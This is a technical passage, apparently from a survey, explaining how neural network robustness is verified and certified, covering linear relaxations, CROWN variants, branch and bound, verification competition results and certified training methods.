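The three inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU, so no convex relaxation that uses only the neuron's own input and output can be tighter. Relaxing the mixed-integer encoding so that the switch δ can take any value between 0 and 1, then eliminating δ from its four inequalities, gives the same three inequalities.

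For the two-neuron network, the triangle relaxation again gives −0.5. One image that attains this value is (1, 0), where both ReLU inputs equal 1. The true outputs are also 1, but the triangle allows each to be 1.5. These two excesses of 0.5 account for the whole difference between −0.5 and the true minimum of 0.5. The real network has a margin of 0.5 on (1, 0), so this image is not a counterexample. It would be one with k = 1.9, so it can be worth testing the images where a relaxation reaches its minimum.

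Zonotopes, CROWN and the triangle relaxation give the same bound here because both ReLU outputs lower the margin, so the bound depends only on the upper line. The methods can differ when some outputs raise the margin, because the lower constraints then also affect the bound.

The triangle relaxation takes much more computation than CROWN. To minimise the margin, the verifier must solve a linear program for each wrong class, and the variables of each program include every neuron. Finding the tightest possible l and u takes two more linear programs for each neuron. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that verifiers based on linear programs also cannot make good use of GPUs.

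### Tuning the slopes with α-CROWN

Xu and colleagues proposed α-CROWN as a way to get most of the benefit of the linear program without solving it. CROWN's bound is valid for any slopes between 0 and 1, with a separate slope for each unstable neuron. α-CROWN computes the bound and its gradient with respect to every slope, moves the slopes in the direction that raises the bound, and repeats. It can stop at any time because every intermediate bound is sound.

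A variant of the two-neuron network shows the effect. Suppose the margin is

m = 0.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1

where the last term reaches the output through a ReLU that is always on. The true minimum is 0.5. If both unstable neurons have the slope α, the backward pass gives m ≥ 0.5 + (2α − 1)·x1, whose lowest value is 0.5 − |2α − 1|. The usual choices, α = 0 and α = 1, both give −0.5 and fail to prove robustness. With α = 1/2 the bound is exactly 0.5. Gradient ascent moves the slopes towards this value.

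If l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program with the triangle relaxation. But α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that program, because the slopes in early layers also affect l and u in later ones, which a linear program has to treat as constants. In an example that Xu and colleagues plot, the tuned bound soon becomes tighter than that of the linear program that started from the same l and u. A new linear program with the improved l and u then gives a slightly tighter bound still. They say that computing the tuned bounds is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which verifies neural networks that control machines, also describes the tuned bounds as competitive with linear programs.

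The leading tools are still based on these bounds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN took first place, running on a machine with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. The tool combines tuned linear bounds with case splitting and cutting planes.

### Convolution, pooling and attention

Linear bounds pass through linear operations such as convolution and average pooling without loss.

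Max pooling, which outputs the largest of a group of values, is not linear. A simple pair of linear bounds exists if each value v_i lies between l_i and u_i:

- max v_i ≥ (sum of v_i − u_i) + max u_i
- max v_i ≤ (sum of v_i − l_i) + max l_i

These bounds can be loose. For two values a and b between 0 and 1, the second inequality gives max(a, b) ≤ a + b, which may be as high as 2. Rewriting max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b) and using the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5. The true maximum is 1, which interval arithmetic gives when applied directly to the max operation. The bound therefore depends on how the verifier writes the layer as well as on the relaxation. But direct intervals lose the connection between the output and the two inputs, which the verifier may need to bound later layers.

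Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention, are harder to bound. For each patch, the network computes a score for every patch as a product of two vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses the weights to average another set of vectors, one per patch. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) therefore treats attention as two matrix products and a softmax, each of which needs its own linear bounds.

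Both factors in these products depend on the image, so the verifier has to bound the product of two uncertain numbers. Suppose p is at least l_p and q is at least l_q. Then (p − l_p)·(q − l_q) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

p·q ≥ l_q·p + l_p·q − l_p·l_q

The upper limits of p and q give a second lower bound, and mixing lower and upper limits gives two upper bounds. *GEAR* (2026) explains that a linear program can keep all four constraints, whereas backward propagation uses only one per product, depending on the sign of the product's coefficient. CROWN makes the same compromise by using a single lower bound for each ReLU.

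*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) identifies the softmax as the reason transformers remain harder to verify than other networks. Each weight depends on all the scores, because the weights must add up to 1. General-purpose verifiers put linear bounds on the separate weights, then combine those bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* instead finds the exact minimum of the weighted combination of the patches' values, given an interval for each score. Raising one score while the others stay fixed moves the combination in only one direction, so a minimum lies at a corner of the box of possible scores. At that corner, patches with low values have their highest possible scores, and patches with high values have their lowest. After sorting the patches by value, a verifier has to check only about as many corners as there are patches.

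The result is exact for that one step, but it does not account for any dependence between the scores, because the calculation starts from a separate interval for each.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that zonotopes, CROWN, DeepPoly and interval bounds all approximate the same linear program. That program relaxes every unstable ReLU to a triangle, using the tightest l and u that the triangles in earlier layers allow. No method that relaxes each ReLU separately can give a better bound than this program.

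Some earlier verifiers used the dual problem, which attaches a multiplier to each constraint and searches for the multipliers that give the highest lower bound. Salman and colleagues proved that this approach has the same limit. The limit also applies to the later α-CROWN, because it too bounds every neuron with lines around the triangle. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program whose l and u are loose, but not a tighter bound than the one whose l and u are as tight as the triangles allow.

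Until then, nobody knew how much the limit mattered in practice, because the best linear program took too much computation to solve routinely. Salman and colleagues solved it on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes, using a separate program for each bound on each neuron. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows results for three MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with error rates converted to accuracies.

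| How the network was trained | ε | Certified by a fast method | Certified by the best triangle program | Certified by mixed-integer programming | Upper limit from counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 24.15% | 34.30% | 51.33% | 79.57% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.66% | 38.41% | 65.63% | 83.75% |
| To make a relaxed bound succeed | 0.1 | 81.68% | 82.76% | 85.55% | 85.55% |

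The fast method sets its bounds by a simple rule, much as CROWN does. For the first two networks, replacing it with the best triangle program raised certified accuracy by about 10 percentage points but left it about 45 points below the upper limit. Some of that gap might be images with counterexamples that nobody found. But the mixed-integer solver, with up to an hour per image, certified 17 points more than the triangle program on the first network and 27 points more on the second, so at least that much of the gap is due to the relaxation.

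The third network's training, by contrast, had rewarded a good relaxed bound, and the triangle program came within 3 points of the exact answer. The barrier is therefore much smaller for networks trained to suit the verifier, though it remains a serious obstacle for those trained without verification in mind.

A second experiment measured the largest radius at which each method could prove robustness. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, an attack found counterexamples at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These figures come from only ten images per dataset. They may also overstate how loose the relaxation is, because the attack may have missed closer counterexamples.

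For the two-neuron network with k = 1.9, the triangle relaxation gives a margin of at least 1.9 − 3r in a ball of radius r, which proves robustness for any radius below about 0.63. The nearest counterexample is at a distance of 0.95, about 1.5 times as far. Interval bounds give a margin of at least 1.9 − 4r, which proves robustness only for radii below 0.475.

### Constraints over several neurons or inputs

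In the two-neuron network, the two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2. No set of constraints that treats each ReLU's input as a single number can express this limit. At (1, 0), each ReLU's triangle allows an output as high as 1.5, so the two can sum to 3.

One solution is to constrain both outputs together. Adding the inequality z1 + z2 ≤ 2 to the linear program gives a margin of at least 0.5 for k = 2.5, which is the exact answer. Verifiers that work this way compute joint constraints for small groups of neurons in the same layer. They have to choose the groups carefully, because a layer with 300 unstable neurons has 44,850 pairs and far more groups of three or more.

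*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit while still handling one neuron at a time. It relates a neuron's output to each of its inputs separately instead of only to their weighted sum. In the two-neuron network, such constraints include

- z1 ≤ 1 + x2
- z2 ≤ 1 − x2

The first constraint holds because x1 is at most 1, so x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2, which is never negative. The second holds for the same reason. Adding them gives z1 + z2 ≤ 2, which again proves a margin of 0.5. In the paper's experiments, a fast algorithm with constraints of this kind outperformed the best possible algorithm within the barrier.

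The two families of relaxation differ even on very simple functions. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing max(x, y) gets exact bounds from the triangle relaxation on every box of inputs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of y + ReLU(x − y), a network which computes max(x, y), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Adding a constraint that links the ReLU's output to y lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to the correct value of 1.

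Using a separate interval for each neuron's input also introduces error, because it amounts to enclosing all the inputs in a box. The box is especially loose for ℓ2 perturbations, which form a ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times as far for an MNIST image. Semidefinite programs, which also constrain products of neuron values, can describe the ball much more closely. According to *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), these programs require too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons, whereas linear bound propagation scales to millions. Chiu and colleagues build some of the semidefinite constraints into backward propagation. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this improved verified accuracy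 against ℓ2 perturbations by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

Constraints over more neurons do not fully remove the problem. Mao and colleagues give an example in which the first part of a network outputs a pair of ReLU values (u1, u2), which can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1). A convex set that contains the first two points must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is 0 at that midpoint and at least 1 at every pair the network can produce. Any convex relaxation that works layer by layer therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less, however many neurons its constraints cover.

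Relaxing several layers jointly does not solve this in general. Mao and colleagues proved that jointly relaxing any fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, still gives an arbitrarily large error on some networks. They verified their results in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A complete verifier therefore cannot rely on such a relaxation alone, and usually splits the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough to settle each one.

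## Branch and bound, and the size of network that can be verified

**Branch and bound** combines the relaxations with the case splitting of the exact solvers. The verifier runs a loop:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, answer "holds".
2. If not, look for a counterexample, for instance at the image where the relaxed margin is lowest. If there is one, answer "violated".
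3. Otherwise, pick an unstable neuron and split the set in two, with the neuron's input positive in one part and negative in the other.
4. Bound the margin on each part. Drop the parts with a positive bound and go back to step 2 with the rest.
5. Answer "holds" when no part is left, or "unknown" when time runs out.

A mixed-integer solver also uses branch and bound, and it computes its bounds by solving linear programs. Most leading verifiers compute bounds by linear bound propagation instead, because it runs well on GPUs.

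Splitting tightens the bound because a neuron with a known state needs no relaxation. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, the bound can be exact, so the loop is complete for ReLU networks. It still takes exponential time in the worst case.

The two-neuron network with k = 2.5 needs three cases. The table gives the linear lower bound on the margin at each stage, computed as in CROWN.

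| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.5 − x1 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 negative | 1.5 − (x1 − x2)/2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 positive | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 |
| x1 + x2 positive, x1 − x2 negative | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 |
| x1 + x2 positive, x1 − x2 positive | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 |

The first split settles the case where x1 + x2 is negative. The bound for the other case stays at −0.5 because the relaxation of the second neuron is still too loose. Splitting that neuron settles both remaining parts. For k = 1.9, the loop can stop at step 2 with the counterexample (1, 0).

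A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting x1 at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes, and recomputing the linear bounds in each box proves the property for k = 2.5. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image would give 2^784 boxes. Ladner and colleagues report that the verifier PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

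Activation functions other than ReLU don't divide naturally into two cases. For these, α,β-CROWN uses GenBaB, which splits a nonlinear function's input range into pieces that straight lines fit more closely. Each split improves the fit, but unlike the fit for a ReLU, it never becomes exact.

### Using the split in the bound

Splitting on a neuron fixes its state in each part, and with it the sign of its input s. Ignoring the sign can make the bound worse than before the split. For example, the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x1 + x2) is never below 0.5. When the neuron is on, the margin equals 0.5 + x1 + x2, but minimizing this formula over the whole square gives −1.5, at (−1, −1), where the neuron is off.

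A linear program can include the constraint s ≥ 0 directly. β-CROWN, an algorithm from 2021, builds it into backward propagation. For any number β ≥ 0,

margin ≥ (linear bound) − β·s wherever s ≥ 0

because the subtracted term is never negative there. In the example, β = 1 cancels x1 + x2 and leaves 0.5, the exact answer. For a part with s ≤ 0, the verifier adds β·s instead.

Each split neuron has its own multiplier β, which the algorithm tunes by gradient ascent along with the slopes α. This takes little extra computation, because the backward pass only has to add one number to each split neuron's coefficient. If no image satisfies all the splits, larger multipliers can push the bound above zero and settle the part.

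### Cutting planes and learned clauses

Splitting takes a lot of computation if one relationship between neurons, missing from the relaxation, keeps many parts unsettled. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that removes some of the impossible combinations a relaxation allows. One example is z1 + z2 ≤ 2, the limit on the two ReLU outputs that gave the exact bound for the two-neuron network.

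GCP-CROWN (2022) gives each cutting plane a multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for splits. For any γ ≥ 0, the inequality implies

2.5 − z1 − z2 ≥ 2.5 − z1 − z2 + γ·(z1 + z2 − 2)

With γ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5, which proves the property without any split.

The verifier also needs a way to find useful inequalities. BICCOS (2024) gets them from parts of the search that are already settled. Suppose the verifier has settled the part where neuron p is on, q is on and r is off, and then finds that the proof still works without the assumption about p. No counterexample anywhere in the perturbation set can have q on and r off. If δ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, then every remaining counterexample must satisfy

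δ(q) ≤ δ(r)

The verifier can use this inequality in the unexamined part, where p is off. Removing the assumption about p makes the result much more useful because a rule about fewer neurons excludes more activation patterns. A rule about two neurons excludes a quarter of all patterns, while a rule about twenty excludes about one in a million.

NeuralSAT records the same kind of fact in logical form, using clause learning, a technique from programs that solve problems like 3-SAT. In the example, it would record the clause "q is off or r is on", and whenever the search later turned q on, it would turn r on too, without a new split. A separate component computes bounds to determine whether the current choices still allow a counterexample. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, unlike many other verifiers.

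### Removing what is settled and choosing the next split

A bound can fail for a whole part and still settle most of the inputs in it. Clip-and-Verify, which α,β-CROWN added in 2025, removes those inputs and recomputes the neurons' bounds on what remains. In the two-neuron network, the first bound was 0.5 − x1, which is already positive wherever x1 is below 0.5. The verifier therefore needs to consider only x1 between 0.5 and 1. In this smaller box, both ReLU inputs lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of −2 and 2, and the new bound is

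m ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1

Its lowest value is 0.1, so the property holds, again without a split. The α,β-CROWN team told Kaulen and colleagues that the method cut both problem size and running time by over 50% in proofs about the stability of neural controllers, which is a different task from image classification.

When the verifier has to split, the choice of neuron matters a great deal, because splitting one that barely affects the margin doubles the number of parts and leaves both bounds almost unchanged. Lookahead branching tries several candidate splits, bounds the resulting parts and keeps the split that tightens the bounds most. FSB, one of the best existing rules, is a limited version of this method.

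The trial splits can also yield facts worth keeping. If the part with a neuron off closes during a trial, any remaining counterexample must have that neuron on. In July 2026, researchers reported that adding lookahead to the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou consistently sped them up and let them solve up to 57% more instances.

### Reusing a proof for related questions

A user may have many questions about one image, such as whether its label stays the same under arbitrary changes to any three pixels. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so it would help if one proof could cover many of them.

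One way to share proofs is to store a template, a box of neuron values at some intermediate layer that the verifier has proved always leads to the right label. For each new question, the verifier computes bounds up to that layer. If the bounds fit inside the template, the verifier can finish the proof without analysing the later layers.

*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple estimate of the saving. If a template sits after layer k of L layers that take equal time, and covers a fraction ρ of the questions, it saves ρ·(L − k)/L of the total time, minus the time needed to make and check templates. With seven layers, a template after the second layer that covers half the questions saves at most 36%.

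Making a template cover that many questions can be hard, because any neuron that is unstable for one of them must also be unstable in the template. If different questions make different neurons unstable, the template includes all of those neurons and may be too loose to prove anything.

Das and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with seven fully connected layers, trained by six different methods. The usefulness of templates varied widely, and for some networks they were very unlikely to save time. Their tool, FastCert, runs a small sample of questions to determine where to place templates, or whether to use any. On average it was 1.13 times as fast as an earlier method of sharing proofs. This modest gain applies to related questions about the same image, so it doesn't reduce the work of verifying the next test image.

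### The verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, is the main public comparison of verifiers. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose time limits total at most six hours. In 2025, teams chose their verifiers' settings before the organisers published the final instances, and the organisers then ran every verifier on rented machines of equal cost.

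A tool earns 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or running out of time. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, then add up the scores across benchmarks. Speed affects the score only through the time limit.

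The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks, each of which at least half the teams had voted for, and 9 extended ones. Kaulen and colleagues report these regular-track scores, out of a possible 1600:

| Verifier | Score in 2025 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 |
| CORA | 987.2 |
| NNV | 796.4 |
| nnenum | 740.3 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 |

In July 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again with 2344.0 points out of 2400 and solved 3,164 instances. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2278.6. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines most of the known techniques: linear bounds, zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. PyRAT came third with 1813.6. NeuralSAT fell to fourth with 1725.5 because it lost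 all its points on two benchmarks for wrong answers.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of the image benchmarks in 2026, based on data Ladner and colleagues published. ResNets are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small colour photographs with 100 and 200 classes respectively.

| Benchmark | Networks | Parameters (weights and constants) | Instances | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
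|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Two ResNets | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | One ResNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| ViT (CIFAR-10 images) | Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Three binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet photographs) | One convolutional network | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

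VGG-16 was in the extended track in 2025 and the regular track in 2026. The traffic-sign networks have weights of only 1 or −1, and an activation function that jumps between those two values. No tool proved robustness for any traffic-sign instance, but α,β-CROWN still got the full 100 points on that benchmark because it found the most counterexamples.

### Why a score is not a certified accuracy

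α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances, but the benchmark leaves out easy images, so this figure is not the share of test images the verifier could settle. The benchmark's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, removed images that plain CROWN can verify. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the instances, to catch unsound verifiers. They filtered TinyImageNet similarly. For the vision transformers, they removed images that CROWN-like bounds easily verify and images for which a strong attack finds a counterexample.

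Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 images. Simple bounds verify 500 and an attack breaks 300, which leaves 200 difficult images for a benchmark. If a verifier proves 120 of these, its solved rate is 60%. Together, the three steps have settled 920 of the original 1,000 images, and the network's certified accuracy is 62%. A network with a much lower certified accuracy could have the same solved rate if simple bounds verified fewer of its images and the attack broke more.

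A benchmark introduced in 2026 shows the effect with real data. Kaulen trained six convolutional networks to be certifiably robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier settled 95% of the 60,000 cases. Kaulen then selected 60 cases for the competition, including 18 on which the verifier had run out of time and 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, or 63%. The competition used the same networks and verifier, so most of the difference comes from the selection, and some from the shorter time limit, which averaged six minutes.

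Filtering can also hide wrong answers. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it settled only 49 of 200 on CIFAR-100. Its answers may be right, but the filter had removed nearly all instances with counterexamples that an attack could find, so a wrong "holds" would probably have gone unnoticed. The benchmark's designers warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

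Solved counts are more useful for comparing methods on the same instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced no proofs. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple produced 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, produced 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. A simple attack evidently comes much closer to the state of the art than a simple proof method does, although the comparison overstates the benefit of branch and bound because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

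### How these networks compare with those in use

Most of the image networks in the competition are small by current standards. ResNet-50, a photograph classifier from 2015 that is still common, has about 25 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as the largest ResNet in the table. The base version of the original vision transformer from 2020 has 86 million, more than a thousand times as many as the competition's transformers. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, while the competition's have two or three layers with three heads. The largest version of DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025 as a basis for other systems, has nearly 7 billion parameters.

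VGG-16 has more parameters than the base vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 of its instances. This is an achievement and shows that the software can process a network of this size, but not that it could prove robustness on most photographs when every pixel may change by a visible amount. The instances range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A single pixel can affect only 576 of the about 3.2 million neurons in VGG-16's first layer, so the rest are certain to be stable.

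How hard a network is to verify depends less on its size than on its number of unstable neurons, as in the experiments of Tjeng and colleagues. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 of its instances in 2026, while PyRAT solved 94.

A larger perturbation ball has the same effect, because it makes more neurons unstable. For its vision transformers, the competition limits changes to the input image to 1/255 per colour value, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Even at that radius, α,β-CROWN did not settle 77 of the 200 selected cases in the 100 seconds allowed for each. The designers had already made these transformers shallow and narrow and replaced their usual normalisation layers to make verification easier. The two networks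 classify only 60% and 62% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas good ordinary classifiers exceed 95%.

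## Training and smoothing networks so that they can be certified

In **certified training**, researchers train a network to be easier to verify instead of building a stronger verifier. On MNIST, the best methods produce networks that a verifier can prove robust on about 94% of test images at ε = 0.3. Without certified training, verification can fail on most images at a much smaller ε. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST classifiers for accuracy alone and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each. It proved robustness for 82 images on average at ε = 0.006, but only 22 at ε = 0.008.

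Some of those failures may be real, since a network trained only for accuracy often has counterexamples nearby. But networks that withstand attacks can also be hard to certify. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current network and adjusts its weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. De Palma trained a CIFAR-10 network this way. It correctly classified 88.2% of unaltered images and 73.3% under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, but a branch-and-bound verifier with ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. About seven in ten images therefore remained undecided, neither misclassified under attack nor certified.

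One reason is that large weights can cancel. A network can compute ReLU(x + 1) directly, or as 10·ReLU(x + 1) − 9·ReLU(x + 1). For x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0 and 2 for the direct form, but −18 and 20 for the difference. Ordinary and adversarial training depend only on the scores of particular images, so neither favours the form with the tighter bounds.

### Training on a worst-case bound

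Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. For two classes, the usual loss is

loss = log(1 + exp(−m))

where m is the margin. With more classes, the formula has one exponential for each wrong class. Ordinary training uses the margin on the unaltered image, and adversarial training uses the lowest margin that an attack finds in the perturbation set. Certified training uses a lower bound on the margin, usually from interval bound propagation. For the two-neuron network with k = 2.5, the three losses are:

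| Training method | Margin in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5, at the reference input | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.5, if the attack finds the true minimum | 0.47 |
| Certified | −1.5, the interval bound | 1.70 |

The true worst-case loss is never below the adversarial loss, because an attack may miss the worst image, and never above the certified loss.

Training on the bound changes the network. Suppose the hidden neurons are ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and ReLU(x1 − w·x2), and w starts at 1. The true minimum margin is k − 2 for any w between 0 and 1, so adversarial training does not favor any of these values, even with a perfect attack. The interval bound is k − 2 − 2w, so training on it lowers w, and at w = 0 the bound equals the true minimum. If k = 2.5, even the weakest verifier can then prove robustness.

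The price is that the network now ignores x2. If that pixel carried useful information, the network will misclassify more unaltered images.

Training on interval bounds is also easily destabilized. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that Gowal and colleagues' original 2019 method raised ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the training data to keep training stable, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

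### Mixing attacks with bounds

Pure interval training restricts the network more than necessary, so the leading methods combine the interval loss with an adversarial one. The simplest, MTL-IBP, uses

loss = λ·(interval loss) + (1 − λ)·(adversarial loss)

For CIFAR-10, De Palma set λ, the share of interval loss, to 0.004 at ε = 2/255 and to 0.5 at ε = 8/255. A small share is evidently enough at the smaller radius but not at the larger one. Another method, SABR, finds an adversarial example and computes interval bounds over a small box around it instead of the whole ball.

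These mixed losses are not valid upper bounds on the worst-case loss. The final certificate does not depend on them, however, because a sound verifier checks the trained network, usually by branch and bound.

### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

Researchers have mostly found that training with tighter bounds produces worse networks, even though tighter bounds prove more. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report that training with tighter linear relaxations consistently gives worse results than training with intervals, and they summarise two explanations.

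Jovanović and colleagues blame the shape of the loss, which tighter relaxations make discontinuous and harder to optimise. CROWN's usual rule for choosing its lower line can cause such a discontinuity. Suppose the input of a ReLU has a lower limit of −2. If its upper limit is 1.99, CROWN chooses the slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If the upper limit rises to 2.01, CROWN switches to the slope 1, and the lower bound drops to −2, while the interval bound stays at 0. A tiny change in a weight can therefore make CROWN's bound jump, and the gradient does not reflect the jump.

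Mao and colleagues found that interval training produces networks whose interval bounds are closer to their true output ranges, while training with other relaxations does not. The example with w shows why this is plausible. Training with an exact bound would have left the network as hard to verify as before, because that bound is the same for every w between 0 and 1.

Both explanations may be right. In 2025, Balauca and colleagues showed that smoothing the loss makes it possible to train with tight relaxations, which gives some support to the explanation based on discontinuity.

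Looser bounds do not always train better networks, and some earlier comparisons probably reflected how well each method had been tuned. CROWN-IBP bounds the hidden neurons with intervals but uses CROWN's tighter method for the final scores. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retuned CROWN-IBP and pure interval training on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.9% at ε = 2/255, compared with 56.0% for pure intervals, and its ordinary accuracy was also higher. At ε = 8/255, pure intervals had the higher certified accuracy, at 35.4% compared with 34.4%. With its best settings, CROWN-IBP kept the tighter bound in the loss until the end of training at the smaller radius but dropped it almost entirely at the larger one.

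### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones. Two papers from 2026 use distillation to try to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks. Distillation trains one network (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). In both papers, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student.

De Palma trains the student network to match the teacher's activations just before the last layer, and also trains it on a mixture of attacks and interval bounds. Averaged over six training runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, adding the teacher raised ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At ε = 8/255, it raised ordinary accuracy by about one point and left certified accuracy roughly unchanged.

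Melis and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes. The teacher sees the unaltered image and the student sees an attacked version of it. The loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

- how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's
- the student's interval loss, which does not involve the teacher

The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target for the margin between class scores. If the teacher assigns 90% to "cat" and 5% to "dog", the student should score "cat" above "dog" by log(90/5), or about 2.9. The usual adversarial loss has no such target, since it keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother, though they do not test this separately.

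The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The "about 0%" figure for the teacher comes from only the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds per image. For the student, the attack's upper limit on robust accuracy is only 3.3 percentage points above the verifier's lower limit, so a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points. At ε = 8/255, the difference is less than one point. For networks trained this way, the network now limits certified accuracy more than the verifier does.

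Melis and colleagues certified 65.2% of images with their own method and 59.8% with De Palma's, using the same teacher and settings for both. De Palma's method had slightly higher ordinary accuracy. But it certified an average of 64.4% in De Palma's own runs, so most of the difference seems to come from the choice of teacher and the tuning, and the advantage of Melis's method is probably less than one percentage point.

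### Networks with a built-in limit on change

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If L is known for a network's scores, one run of the network on an image is enough to certify a radius around it. For Euclidean distance, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the formula

radius = margin / (√2·L)

The factor of √2 is needed because the correct class's score can fall while another rises. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.8, no perturbation of Euclidean length below about 0.57 can change the label.

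Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L for the whole network. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. In the two-neuron network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the last by at most √2, so L = 2. The output of this network is already a margin, so the formula needs no extra √2. For k = 1.9, the certified radius at (0, 0) is 1.9/2 = 0.95. This is exact, because the nearest counterexample is (0.95, 0).

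For most trained networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is much too large to be a useful bound. If each of ten layers can stretch some vector by a factor of 3, the product is 59,049, even if no change to an image is ever stretched that much by every layer. A Lipschitz network avoids this by design, usually by giving every layer a constant of 1 so that the product is also 1. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Training then has to produce large margins between class scores within that limit.

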